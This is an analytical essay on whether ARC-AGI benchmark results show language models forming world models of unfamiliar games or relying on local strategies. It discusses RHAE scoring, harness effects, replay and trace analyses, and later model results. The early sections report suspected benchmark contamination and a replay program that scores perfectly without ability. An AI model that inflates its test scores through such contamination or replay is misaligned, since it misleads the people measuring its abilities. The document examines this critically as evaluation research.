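# Do abstract reasoning benchmarks show whether language models build world models or rely on local strategies?

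## What the benchmarks test and what a world model would be

An abstract reasoning benchmark tests whether a solver can infer an unfamiliar rule from little evidence and apply it to a new case. The best-known series is ARC-AGI. The AI researcher François Chollet published its first generation in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded with Mike Knoop, now runs the series. On the newest generation, ARC-AGI-3, the best score by a language model rose from 0.50% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September under the foundation's standard test setup. People disagree about what such a score shows. The model may have found the rule that governs the whole task or strung together moves that happen to work, or the score may depend mainly on how the testers ran the test.

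A small puzzle with three example pairs of grids illustrates the disagreement. In each left-hand grid, a coloured block sits three rows above the bottom row of a black field. In the right-hand grid, the same block is on the bottom row. The solver then gets a fourth left-hand grid and has to draw its partner. Most people would say that the block falls to the floor, but "move the block down three rows" fits the examples just as well. Falling is the intended rule because it is the one the designer had in mind, and moving down three rows is an unintended rule. The two rules give different answers if the block in the fourth grid starts at another height, such as five rows up. If it also starts three rows up, a correct answer doesn't show which rule the solver used.

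### Three generations of one benchmark

ARC-AGI-1 consists of puzzles like this one, each with a handful of worked examples on grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper introducing the newest generation, traces the design to an essay in which Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills rather than by how well it does one task. Every puzzle therefore has its own rule, so memorising one answer does not help with the next. The only prior knowledge the puzzles assume is some basic geometry and the idea that things hold together as objects.

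ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but made the rules more complex, with several steps to carry out in order or shapes that stand for something else. People spend an average of about 30 seconds on an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds on an ARC-AGI-2 task, but they can solve both kinds. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on that year's competition, two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks scored 97% and 98%, and they missed different tasks. Of the untrained members of the public who attempted each ARC-AGI-2 task, at least two solved it.

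Models now score close to the maximum on both static tests. *Results*, ARC Prize's running list of scores, has OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026. The foundation doubts that high scores on these puzzles still mean what they once did. A developer can have a model generate and solve new puzzles in the same style, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning, repeating this millions of times. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper states a belief that something like this has happened, intentionally or not, and cites a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think as evidence. The foundation sent the grids as bare arrays of integers and never named the benchmark or its colours, yet the model's reasoning used ARC-AGI's colour code, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta. This is good evidence that the model had met ARC-AGI data in training. It is weaker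 evidence about how the model solves the private puzzles, since a model can know the format well and still have to work out each new rule.

The worry is that a system's score on a test (its performance) may not reflect the general ability the test is meant to measure (its competence). In an extreme case, the foundation published a program that has no such ability but scores 100% on all the public ARC-AGI-3 games by replaying the recorded moves of human players. Test conditions can also keep a capable system from using its abilities, so that its score understates its competence.

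ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and acts in turns, and nothing moves while the player thinks. The player can press up to six keys, one of which undoes the last move, or click any cell, but each game uses only some of these actions. The prompt for every model opens with "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." Nobody tells the player what counts as winning or what the keys do. The games contain no letters, digits or recognisable pictures, and no conventions such as green for "go". Their names are four-character codes because a descriptive title might give away the aim.

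In the game cd82, for example, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint. The aim is to reproduce a target pattern in the corner of the screen by turning the container the right way before each dip, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. A player has to find all of this out by pressing keys and watching what happens.

Each game has at least six levels, and the first is an easy tutorial. Later levels combine what the player has learned with new mechanics, and the designers considered it a mistake for a game only to get larger. They wanted random play to solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, but allowed a higher rate for tutorials. Random play wins the first level of the game ls20 once in 355 tries. Clearing a first level is therefore modest evidence of understanding, and clearing the last is considerably stronger evidence.

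The benchmark has 135 games, 25 public and 110 private. The foundation tests commercial models on 55 of the private games and keeps the other 55 for its competition. The private games are harder and share few mechanics with the public ones, so practice on the public games should not help much. Official scores come only from private games.

The foundation often says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that each game can be solved by some people. About ten people tried each game, and it was included if at least two of them finished every level. The per-game counts in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts at the public games, or 42%. Results varied widely between games. All ten players finished r11l, but only two of fourteen finished bp35.

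### World models and local strategies

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper names four abilities that the games require: exploring, modelling, setting goals, and planning. It defines modelling as turning raw observations into a world model that "can predict future states and outcomes". From here on, "world model" means a representation of a task's objects, rules and goal that predicts what actions will do, including in situations not yet seen. A local strategy is a procedure that gives correct moves or answers in some situations without representing the rule that governs all of them.

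A world model and a local strategy differ in what they predict in situations the player has not met, so a test confined to familiar situations cannot distinguish them. For example, two players of cd82 might finish the same level with different understanding. One has noticed that a certain key turns the container and another dips it, and has found a sequence of presses that produced the target. The other understands that the container's orientation determines which side takes the paint. No observer could tell them apart on that level. Given a new target, the player who understands orientation can say which way to turn the container before pressing a key. The other player can repeat the sequence, which works if the new target happens to resemble the old one, or go back to trying things.

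This is the main reason for using games with levels. Each new level is an unseen situation under mostly familiar rules, so a player who cleared the last one by luck or a narrow trick tends to get stuck. It is also why a single right answer to a static puzzle is hard to interpret. In the example of the falling block, what a right answer showed depended on whether the test grid had a gap of three.

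A player can have some parts of a world model and lack others. For example, a player may know exactly what every key does and predict the next frame perfectly, but still fail because they don't know what counts as winning. Whether this player lacks a world model depends partly on how the term is defined, but more practice with the keys would not fix the failure.

Having a false global theory is different from having no global theory. In the falling-block puzzle, a solver convinced that blocks always drop three rows has a wrong theory that covers every grid. It makes definite predictions, so its errors are consistent and one block with a gap of five is enough to refute it. A solver who has only noticed that blocks end up lower makes no prediction that could fail. The score alone doesn't distinguish the two. ARC Prize reports both patterns from mid-2026, with Anthropic's Opus 4.7 committing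 confidently to wrong theories and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 often naming the right idea without settling on it. Either could be described as having no world model, but a solver with a false theory needs to notice that its predictions fail, while a solver without one needs to commit to a theory.

Researchers also use "world model" for two different things. One is knowledge of a domain that a network acquires in training. For example, a network trained on millions of recorded chess games might keep track of the board, or only of which moves tend to follow which. The other is a model of a new environment that a system builds during a single run, in minutes or hours, from what it observes there. ARC-AGI-3 tests for the second kind. Its designers took care to make its games unlike existing games and unlike each other, so a network should not already have a model of a game such as cd82 from training.

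The two are related, since anyone building a model of a new game uses general knowledge, for instance that objects persist and that keys usually move something. But evidence about one doesn't show whether a system has the other. A network might track a chessboard accurately and still fail at an unfamiliar game, while another system might work out an unfamiliar game without having started with any model resembling it. The knowledge is also stored in different places. Domain knowledge is in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In an ordinary test the weights stay fixed during a run, so the system can keep what it learns about a game from turn to turn only in its notes or in the record of its earlier reasoning. If the software around the model discards that record, part of the world model may be lost.

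### How ARC-AGI-3 turns play into a score

A player with a good world model does not need to try every move, because the model already predicts the result. The foundation's score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), builds on this idea by counting only the actions a system takes in the game. Thinking time does not count, so the score measures how much experience of a game a system needs but not how much computation it uses.

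ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the calculation in three steps:

```
level score = (human actions / model's actions)², at most 1.15
game score  = sum of (level number × level score) / sum of all level numbers
total score = average of the game scores
```

The human figure for each level is the median number of actions among first-time players who completed it. When the number of finishers is even, the foundation takes the higher of the two middle values, so third place sets the figure among either four or five finishers. A level the model doesn't finish scores zero, and the model's score for a game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels it completed.

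The foundation's example is a game with five levels. The level numbers add up to 15, so level 1 carries 1/15 of the weight and level 5 carries 5/15. A model that clears level 1 at human pace and then gets stuck scores 6.7% for the game. One that clears the first four levels at human pace scores 10/15, or 66.7%. If a model clears all five but takes twice as many actions as the human baseline on each, it scores (1/2)², or 25%, on every level and for the game.

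Because runs cost tens of thousands of dollars, the foundation stops a model on any level once it has used five times as many actions as a human. A model that finishes every level at this limit scores (1/5)², or 4%. Slowness alone therefore cannot explain an average below 1%, and models must have left levels unfinished in most games. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% at launch, so it can have completed at most six of the 55 games, and that many only if it averaged less than 0.1% on the other 49.

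The true picture was probably worse. Real games have at least six levels, so the tutorial counts for at most 1/21 of a game's score. A model that cleared the tutorial at human pace in two of 55 six-level games, and no other levels, would score 0.17%, close to Opus 4.7's 0.18%.

Scores in the middle of the range are harder to interpret. A result of 30% might mean that a model finished everything with about 1.8 times the human number of actions, or that it played three games in ten at human pace and got nowhere in the rest. ARC Prize had expected inefficient success to be common, but reported in September 2026 that leading models mostly either get stuck or play at roughly human efficiency once they have worked out the mechanics. If that is right, a rising average mainly reflects models working out more games or getting further into them, and to a lesser extent wasting fewer moves.

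Published accounts of the 1.15 cap conflict. The formula in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper caps the ratio of actions before squaring it, which would allow a level score of about 1.32, but the paper's prose and the current official method both give the maximum as 1.15. The difference matters only for scores near 100%, where a surplus on one level can make up for a slow one. In the five-level game, a model at the cap on every level except the fourth could take about 1.3 times the human number of actions there and still get 100%. Under the paper's formula, it could take almost three times the human number. Either way, a perfect score guarantees slightly less than ARC Prize has claimed, which is human efficiency or better on every level.

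### The scores so far

Sources give two launch scores for Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports 0.25%, based on the original scoring, which compared models with the second-best human on each game and gave no credit for beating that person. In April 2026 the foundation switched the comparison to the median player and raised the scoring cap from 1.0 to 1.15, and the revised paper reports 0.50%. More lenient rules cannot fully explain the revised numbers, because the score for OpenAI's GPT 5.4 fell from 0.26% to 0.20%. Differences of a tenth of a percentage point between models with scores this low are not worth interpreting.

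Every score also depends on the harness, the software that gives a model its view of the game, its memory and any tools during a test. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* uses two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories.

The July figures below come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and the September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. "Standard" refers to the ARC Prize Foundation's official setup since the launch.

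| Date (2026) | Model | Harness | ARC-AGI-3 score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| Between March and July | GPT-5.5 | Standard | 0.43% | ARC Prize |
| Between March and July | Claude Opus 4.7 | Standard | 0.18% | ARC Prize |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% | The Decoder |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% | The Decoder |
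| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% | ARC Prize |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| November | GPT-6.2 | No harness listed | 100.00% | ARC Prize |

Like GPT-6.2, other models score near the maximum. The same list gives 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October, and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon in November. The list has no column for the harness, and Astra's score differed by 37 points between the two harnesses on the same day, so the gap between these scores and Astra's 62.7% should not be read as two months of progress.

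Other models from the same weeks are far behind. Meta's Muse Spark Open, listed in October 2026, scores 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1, 57.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 0.42% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scores 94.5%, 78.1% and 5.81%. The scores on the first two tests, which are static, are shares of puzzles solved, while the ARC-AGI-3 scores are RHAE scores, so the two kinds are not strictly comparable. Still, by the arithmetic above, 0.42% means that Muse Spark Open finished very few games or none, while it solved most of the static puzzles. Either the games require something that the grids do not, or training on similar grids had raised the static scores, or both. General claims about what language models can or cannot do were not true of all of them in autumn 2026.

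There are three interpretations of these results. The first, which ARC Prize applied to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, is that models score low because they learn the local effects of individual actions but fail to combine them into a world model. The second, which ARC Prize applied to GPT-6 Astra, is that recent models do build compact, working world models of games they have never seen before. The third, which draws on OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), is that the scores mostly reflect how the test is run, above all how much the harness lets a model remember.

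## The view that low scores show local strategies without a world model

A score below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 has many possible causes. A model might fail to learn what its key presses do, learn this but lose track of it, or learn how the game works and still play badly. On 1 May 2026, ARC Prize argued that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 scored so low because they lacked a world model. It drew on what the models wrote while they played, not just their scores.

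### How ARC Prize read the replays

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 replays and their reasoning traces. A replay is the recorded sequence of a model's actions in a game, and a reasoning trace is the text a model writes as it works through the problem or explains its moves. All the replays come from the 25 public games, with about three per game for each model.

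The foundation first wrote a strategy for each game to serve as the correct answer. It then asked two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, to compare the traces with these strategies and find where the play went wrong. Next it looked for patterns across games, first within each model and then between the two. Finally, a person checked the findings.

This method can distinguish runs with the same score. Suppose two runs both score 0%. In one, the model never notices that a key turns an object. In the other, it notices almost at once and writes the fact down, but never uses it. Only the trace shows the difference, and ARC Prize says it mostly found runs of the second kind.

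### Knowing what the keys do

The clearest case is cd82, the game about dipping a container in paint. Opus 4.7 had correctly identified by step 4 that one key turns the container, and by step 6 that another applies the paint. It never concluded that it should turn the container to the right position, dip it, and repeat until the result matched the target. It scored 0% on the game, so it did not finish even the tutorial. Eight of the eleven people who tried cd82 finished all six levels, according to ARC Prize's human data.

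Six steps is quick, and a lack of observations cannot explain what happened afterwards. The case strongly supports ARC Prize's reading because Opus had the facts it needed for a small world model but missed the relation between them.

In cn04, Opus discovered at step 23 that it could rotate a shape and then place it, which was the right way to interact with the game. But it misidentified the goal, trying to make whole shapes overlap, and by step 60 it was mistaking changes in the top row of the screen for progress. It scored 0%, as it did in cd82, where it had instead failed to connect two actions.

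In this failure, the model identifies a local effect correctly but has a false world model. ARC Prize calls it the most dominant of the three failures it found. It would explain low scores well, because a list of what each key does becomes less and less useful as later levels combine mechanics.

### Seeing a familiar game in an unfamiliar one

ARC Prize also found that the models kept explaining new games as versions of old ones. They mentioned Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong and several others in their traces. GPT-5.5 mistook cd82 for a game about sand or for Flood-It, a puzzle about spreading colour across a board. It also mistook ls20, a game about combining keys, for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks.

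Such an analogy does harm by assigning roles to objects. If a model treats the bar at the bottom as a paddle, it will treat the object in the middle as a ball and use up actions trying to bounce it. The analogy is almost certainly wrong, because ARC-AGI-3 was designed to avoid any likeness to existing games. ARC Prize accepts that more general prior knowledge is useful, such as the idea that solid objects block each other, but it objects to literal analogies, which it traces to the models' training data.

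The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* suggests that this failure fits the idea that language models interpolate between learned patterns instead of forming abstract rules. The article also quotes GPT-5.5's trace on ls20, which is more tentative than the summary: "it could be more like 'Breakout,' with bricks at the top and a paddle". A person seeing the screen for the first time might well make the same guess. It counts as a failure only if the model keeps playing by it after the game has contradicted it. ARC Prize says that this happened, with the analogies "hijacking" the choice of actions.

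The Decoder adds that a human who knows Breakout would almost never make this mistake. That may be true, but nobody recorded what the human players were thinking, and seven of the thirteen people who tried ls20 did not finish it.

### Winning a level without learning the game

The third failure involves models that did clear a level. In ka59, Opus 4.7 cleared level 1 in 37 actions. Its score for the game was 2.04%, and level 1 carries 1/28 of the weight in a seven-level game, so its score on that level was about 57%. This implies a human median of roughly 28 actions, so on level 1 alone the model looked slightly slower than a typical person.

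But Opus misinterpreted clicking as a way to teleport the active character. Level 1 was forgiving enough for this to work, but level 2 required the real mechanic, which involves matching shapes and pushing. Opus then turned its theory into a fixed rule of clicking each target to fill it, and the run never recovered.

In ar25, two pieces move as mirror images of each other. Opus identified the mirrored movement at step 4 and cleared level 1. Level 2 adds a mirror axis that the player can move, which Opus found at step 227. It then turned to rules that the game does not have, such as punching holes.

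These two runs differ, although ARC Prize presents them as the same pattern. In ka59, Opus won level 1 with a false theory and kept it. In ar25, its theory from level 1 was correct for that level, and Opus went wrong later, after correctly spotting what was new. Checking why it had won level 1 would have helped Opus in ka59 but would have done little in ar25, because the movable axis only appeared after that level.

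### What a win should change

Winning can mislead a player about how a game works. In an invented game, a block sits at the left end of a row, and a target square lies at the right end, next to the wall. The player clicks the target, the block ends up there, and level 1 is over. The player can't tell from this win whether the block jumps to whichever cell is clicked or slides in the direction of the click until something stops it.

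Suppose that before clicking, the player gave a 45% chance to jumping, 30% to sliding and 25% to all other rules combined. Suppose also that the other rules, taken together, gave the click a one-in-five chance of winning. Bayes' rule says to multiply each probability by how strongly that rule predicted the result, and then to rescale so that the total is 100%:

```
jump:   45 × 1.0 = 45    45 / 80 = 56%
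slide:  30 × 1.0 = 30    30 / 80 = 38%
other:  25 × 0.2 =  5     5 / 80 =  6%
```

The win is evidence against the other rules, but it doesn't help decide between jumping and sliding. It raised the probability of jumping from 45% to 56%, which feels like confirmation, but it raised the probability of sliding in the same proportion, so jumping is still exactly 1.5 times as likely.

Level 2 has a pillar between the block and the target. The player clicks the target, and the block stops at the pillar. The probability of this outcome was, say, 95% under the sliding rule, 5% under the jumping rule, to allow for some unknown exception, and 20% under the other rules. After this result, the probability of the jumping rule falls to 7% and that of the sliding rule rises to 90%.

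The table compares this player with one who treated the first win as proof of jumping. The last row covers the case where both players click again from a different position and a pillar stops the block again.

| Stage | Careful player: jump / slide / other | Player who took the win as proof |
|---|---|---|
| Before level 1 | 45% / 30% / 25% | 45% / 30% / 25% |
| After the win | 56% / 38% / 6% | 99% / 0.5% / 0.5% |
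| After one blocked click | 7% / 90% / 3% | 90% / 9% / 2% |
| After two blocked clicks | 0.4% / 99% / 0.7% | 34% / 63% / 3% |

The overconfident player does worse because of the mistake but still changes their mind after the second blocked click. Overconfidence after a win therefore cannot fully explain a run like ka59, in which Opus never recovered. Either Opus did not count its failed clicks against its theory, or it never considered the right rule, which amounts to giving that rule a starting probability of 0% that no evidence can raise.

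The careful player could also have told the rules apart on level 1 by clicking an empty cell halfway along the row. The block would land on that cell if it jumps and continue to the wall if it slides. This test takes at most one extra action. In a real game with six levels and a tutorial that takes people ten actions, one extra action on the tutorial would lower the game score by less than one percentage point.

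### Wrong theories and unsettled ones

ARC Prize describes the difference between the two models in terms of compression, or replacing many observations with a short rule that accounts for them. In ar25, for example, the rule "the pieces mirror each other" can replace a long record of which piece moved where. According to ARC Prize, Opus 4.7 compressed its observations into the wrong rule, while GPT-5.5 had trouble compressing them at all.

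ARC Prize compares Opus and GPT-5.5 in two games. In ar25, Opus found the mirror structure almost immediately and acted on it. GPT-5.5 also named the mirror effect, but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi without settling on reflection. In ka59, Opus won level 1 with a false theory. GPT-5.5 correctly described two target outlines and a second character that the player can switch to, but never used that description to make a plan.

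"No world model" describes Opus poorly in ka59, where it had a theory that made predictions, although they were false. The phrase fits GPT-5.5 better, because that model never settled on a theory. It also fits Opus in cd82, where Opus did not connect two correct facts. ARC Prize is inconsistent on this point. It uses "false world model" in its heading but writes below it that the models could not anchor their observations in a world model.

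The term "local strategy" also fits some cases better than others. Opus had one on level 1 of ka59, where its clicks worked, but not for the reason it thought. In cd82 and cn04, it had local knowledge but no procedure that won even the tutorial. Using the same label for all of these cases hides the differences between at least three conditions that lead to low scores: a false theory, no settled theory, and unconnected facts.

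The contrast between the two models may not be very stable either. In its 1 June thread *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize reported that Opus 4.8, the successor to Opus 4.7, cleared three levels of the game dc22, then spent about 490 actions on the fourth and went through five theories that contradicted each other. ARC Prize summarises this as committing to a wrong sub-goal, but cycling through five theories looks at least as much like the fault ARC Prize had found in GPT-5.5 a month earlier.

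### When the setup requires a world model

If GPT-5.5's problem was that it could not form world models, asking it for one should not help. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (May 2026), Rodionov ran GPT-5.5 as a coding agent and told it to write its theory of each game as a Python program that predicts what every action will do.

The setup then pushed the agent to test and simplify its theory. One tool checked whether the program reproduced everything the agent had seen so far. Another played planned moves in the program and the real game together, and stopped as soon as the two screens differed. The agent also received repeated instructions to simplify the program by replacing special cases with shared rules, which is compression in ARC Prize's sense. GPT-5.5 therefore had to commit to a theory and was unlikely to miss a failed prediction.

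Under these conditions, GPT-5.5 finished every level of cd82, cn04, ls20, ka59 and ar25, the five games from which ARC Prize takes its examples. On the official efficiency measure, it scored 100% in ka59 and ar25 but 57% in ls20, where it took 1,600 actions. It finished 15 of the 25 public games and averaged 58% across all 25.

Rodionov's results are strong evidence that GPT-5.5 could build a world model of these games, but weaker evidence about why it failed to do so under ARC Prize's setup. His agent had different instructions, but it also had more memory and better tools because it could run code and save files. He says simpler versions of his agent may do about as well, but he does not rely on his trials of those versions because they used an earlier setup in which agents could sometimes reach outside information. The results come from one recorded attempt per game, and he did most of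 the development on one game, ls20.

GPT-5.5 also failed badly in some games, clearing no level of dc22 in 1,586 actions. Rodionov suggests that the agent may sometimes commit too early to a wrong model of the game and then keep refining it. ARC Prize attributed this fault to Opus 4.7, and the opposite fault, never committing to a model of the game, to GPT-5.5. If Rodionov is right, which fault appears depends partly on the setup.

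ARC Prize can accept all of this and still make the narrower claim that, in the spring of 2026, the models did not build adequate world models unless someone told them to and gave them the means. The foundation considers this the relevant test because its human players received no such instructions and had no code interpreter. *ARC-AGI-3* states that the benchmark should not measure how much human intelligence went into designing a system for it.

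### How much the traces can support

GPT-5.5's official score of 0.43% comes from the default test, in which the model returned no reasoning traces. ARC Prize obtained the traces by running the model again in what it calls an analysis mode, which prompts the model to describe how it interprets the game and what it is deciding to try.

This matters most for the contrast between the two models. Asking a model for interpretations tends to produce many of them, so the request may partly explain GPT-5.5's long list of possible genres. Opus 4.7 produced its traces without such a request. The difference in prompts could therefore explain part of why Opus 4.7 settles too early and GPT-5.5 never settles.

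The default test had a related problem. In June, ARC Prize said that under its original prompt, GPT and Gemini models tended to reply with a bare action such as "ACTION1", without writing out their reasoning. Each model carried its reply into the next turn, so a bare action left it no notes to build on. ARC Prize has since changed the prompt, but decided against retesting the six models it had already tested because of the estimated $40,000 cost. GPT-5.5 was probably one of the six. OpenAI investigated because of ARC Prize's analysis, and blames much of a later model's confusion on the harness discarding its reasoning.

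ARC Prize's two accounts of how Opus 4.7 played level 1 of ar25 give a more direct reason for caution. In May it said that Opus had correctly read the mirrored movement at step 4. In June it said that Opus had needed 136 actions to brute-force the level and "never verbalized the rule". The accounts may describe different runs, but they could well describe the same one. The game score of 0.15% in the May analysis implies that Opus used more than four times the human number of actions on level 1. If it used 136, the human median would be about 32, which is quite plausible. If the run was the same, ARC Prize drew conflicting conclusions from one trace about whether Opus had found the rule, which is what the method is supposed to establish.

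Such a disagreement could easily arise, because a reader who already has the correct strategy will recognise any sentence that resembles it. If a model writes down twenty ideas and one is right, the reader may mark this as the moment when the model found the answer and then lost it, even if the model had no more reason to favour that idea than the other nineteen. The risk is greatest for GPT-5.5, because it produced so many ideas. Coding agents did the first reading, but they worked from the same written strategies, so the risk remains. A person checked the findings, but ARC Prize does not say how many they rejected, or whether a second person reading independently would have agreed.

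The analysis also gives no error frequencies. ARC Prize calls one failure dominant without saying how many of the 160 replays showed it, and its examples come from five of the 25 games. The examples show that each failure happened, but not what share of the lost points it caused or whether the two models differed in how often they committed too early. ARC Prize has released its analysis package, so other researchers could count the failures.

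### The missing human comparison

ARC Prize has also published 342 replays of people playing the public games. The replays record what players did but not what they thought, so we can't tell how many people won a level with a false theory. But the results show where players got stuck, which differs a lot between the two games that ARC Prize uses for its third failure.

In ka59, three of the ten people finished all seven levels, two cleared only level 1, and three cleared none. Opus 4.7 completed at least as many levels as half of the people. The tutorial may explain the click badly, for people as well as models. In ar25, by contrast, nine of the ten people cleared at least five of the eight levels, and the tenth cleared none. Opus got stuck on level 2, but nobody who cleared level 1 did. The ar25 run is therefore stronger evidence of a difference between people and Opus than the ka59 run.

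The comparison also limits what individual failures can show about a missing ability. If a person wins level 1 of ka59 and then gets stuck, few would conclude that people cannot form world models. The argument about models has to rest on their failures being nearly universal. ARC Prize has stronger evidence for this, since both models scored below 0.5% overall, while OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

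### Whether the models saw the games properly

The ARC-AGI-3 harness sends each screen to the model as a grid of numbers rather than a picture. A model that cannot make out the objects in the grid might look like one that cannot understand the rules. Banwait (2026) argues in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* that this is the benchmark's main problem.

Banwait gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of ls20 in several forms. With the raw numbers, the model used between 200 and 300 actions and did not finish. With a picture of the same screen, it finished in 12 to 24. It took 12 when he added a description of the layout, and 6 when it could also write code. A person takes about 10. The differences are large, but Banwait ran each version once, in October 2026, and ARC Prize's analysis does not cover this model.

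Banwait's other test, however, fits ARC Prize's diagnosis at least as well as his own. On a harder level of ls20, the model used up all its actions when it had only screenshots. When he added a briefing on what each object was and how the mechanics worked, it finished in 6 actions. Banwait concludes that the model could plan all along and that wrong perception had held it back. But the screenshots had already removed the problem with the numbers, and the model still failed. It succeeded only after the briefing gave it most of a world model.

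The disagreement is partly about words. Banwait counts any wrong belief about what an object "is or does" as a perceptual error. By that definition, Opus's belief that a click teleports the character is a perceptual error, while ARC Prize treats it as a flaw in the world model. The two accounts differ in substance on cd82. Opus saw the container turn by step 4 and the paint by step 6, but still made no progress. Better pictures might have helped it recognise the target pattern, but it had already noticed the effects of its own actions.

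ARC Prize's own argument against the perceptual explanation is weaker than it looks. In a variant of the game tr87, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% with no special harness and 97.1% with one built by researchers at Duke University. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as clear evidence that perceiving the frames is not what limits the models. But the Duke harness let the model run Python code on its past observations, and code can find the objects in a grid of numbers, so the harness may have raised the score partly by making up for poor perception.

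### What ARC Prize can say in reply

The analysis uses only public games, which is a much bigger problem for claims of success, including Rodionov's, than for evidence of failure. ARC Prize itself says that scores on public games are not a valid measure of progress, because developers can prepare a system for games that anyone can play. But preparation would raise scores, and these models failed even though ARC Prize made the public games easier than the private ones.

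The objection about GPT-5.5's analysis mode does not affect most of the evidence on Opus 4.7. A separate concern is that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determines its moves, but in ka59 Opus's actions matched its text. It wrote that it should click each target, and then it clicked them.

ARC Prize can also point out that reading traces has led to different conclusions about different models. By July 2026, Anthropic's Opus 5 was writing equations for reflections while it played, as The Decoder reported. In September, ARC Prize read the replays of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and concluded that it built compact world models. The spring analysis would be worth little if reading traces always led to the conclusion that a model lacked understanding. The later readings also mean that the spring analysis applies only to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 as ARC Prize tested them, so it cannot support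 a general claim about language models.

The readers knew the models' scores. Knowing the score will lead a reader to look for confusion in the trace of a model that scored 0.18% and for insight in the trace of one that scored 62.7%. A blind test would be more convincing. Readers would get traces from level 1 without the model's name or score, say whether the model had understood the game, and predict whether it would clear level 2. If their predictions were much more accurate than predictions based only on the number of actions taken on level 1, that would show that readers can tell from a trace whether a model has learned the game.

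## The view that recent models build world models of unfamiliar games

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. ARC Prize read the model's replays and reported that it turned unfamiliar games into "compact symbolic world models", the opposite of what ARC Prize had concluded about GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 four months earlier. ARC Prize cites as evidence the notes Astra kept while playing, the small number of actions it needed, and the programs it wrote when it could run code.

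### Astra's notes

Astra wrote many of the notes that it saved for later turns in a shorthand it made up during the game. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but it found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense. These three come from s5i5, a game in which clicking on controls rotates coloured parts or changes their length:

```
L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…
extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1
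9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)
```

In the first line, "L8" is level 8, "q2" is the current rotation of a hub, and 8 and 14 are colours, so "14=1" means the colour-14 part has length 1. The third line lists the controls. A click at (39,4) shortens the colour-9 part, one at (49,18) rotates, and one at (59,11) lengthens the colour-14 part.

The second line is the most informative of the three. In it, Astra plans to extend the colour-8 part to length 3, pull the colour-10 part back to 2, and then shorten the colour-8 part to 1. A player who only moved each part towards its final length would have no reason to extend the colour-8 part first. The detour makes sense only if Astra expects the longer part to do something useful in the meantime, so the plan depends on a prediction about how the parts affect each other. Opus 4.7 lacked this kind of knowledge in cd82, where it knew what two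 keys did but never combined them.

The quoted notes are weaker evidence for another of ARC Prize's claims, that Astra represented the mechanics of a game as logical rules. They record the state of the game, the controls and the plans, but they don't include a general rule, such as what happens when one part runs into another. The plan suggests that Astra was using such a rule, but ARC Prize does not report whether this plan worked.

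A fourth note comes from wa30, where the player carries things around: "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". It records where the player is, that the player is carrying nothing, and which way the player is facing. Although Astra wrote it at frame 708 of a long run, the note contains no history. In the spring, ARC Prize had said that GPT-5.5 had trouble replacing many observations with a short description, but Astra did this routinely.

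### Why few actions count against trial and error

ARC Prize reports that in the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline leaves out people who gave up on the level.

Blind trial and error could hardly produce such numbers. For example, a level might have six dials, each with four positions and a key that turns it forward one step, and nothing else happens until all six match a pattern on the screen. The dials have 4,096 combinations, so even a search that never repeated one would need about 2,000 presses on average. A player who knows what the keys do and that the dials must match the pattern needs zero to three presses per dial, or about nine in total on average. If the human baseline were 15 presses, ARC Prize would stop a model after 75, when the blind search would have covered less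 than 2% of the combinations.

The player who needs nine presses may also search, but mentally, by working out what a press would do without making it. This requires a model that predicts the result correctly.

A low action count is weaker evidence against a local strategy. Suppose each dial lit up when it reached the right position. A player could then turn each dial until its light came on, without noticing the pattern, and still finish in about nine presses. A low count on one level might therefore mean only that the level rewarded each correct step. It is harder to explain 96% of levels this way, because later levels combine mechanics, and a trick that worked on one level will often fail on the next.

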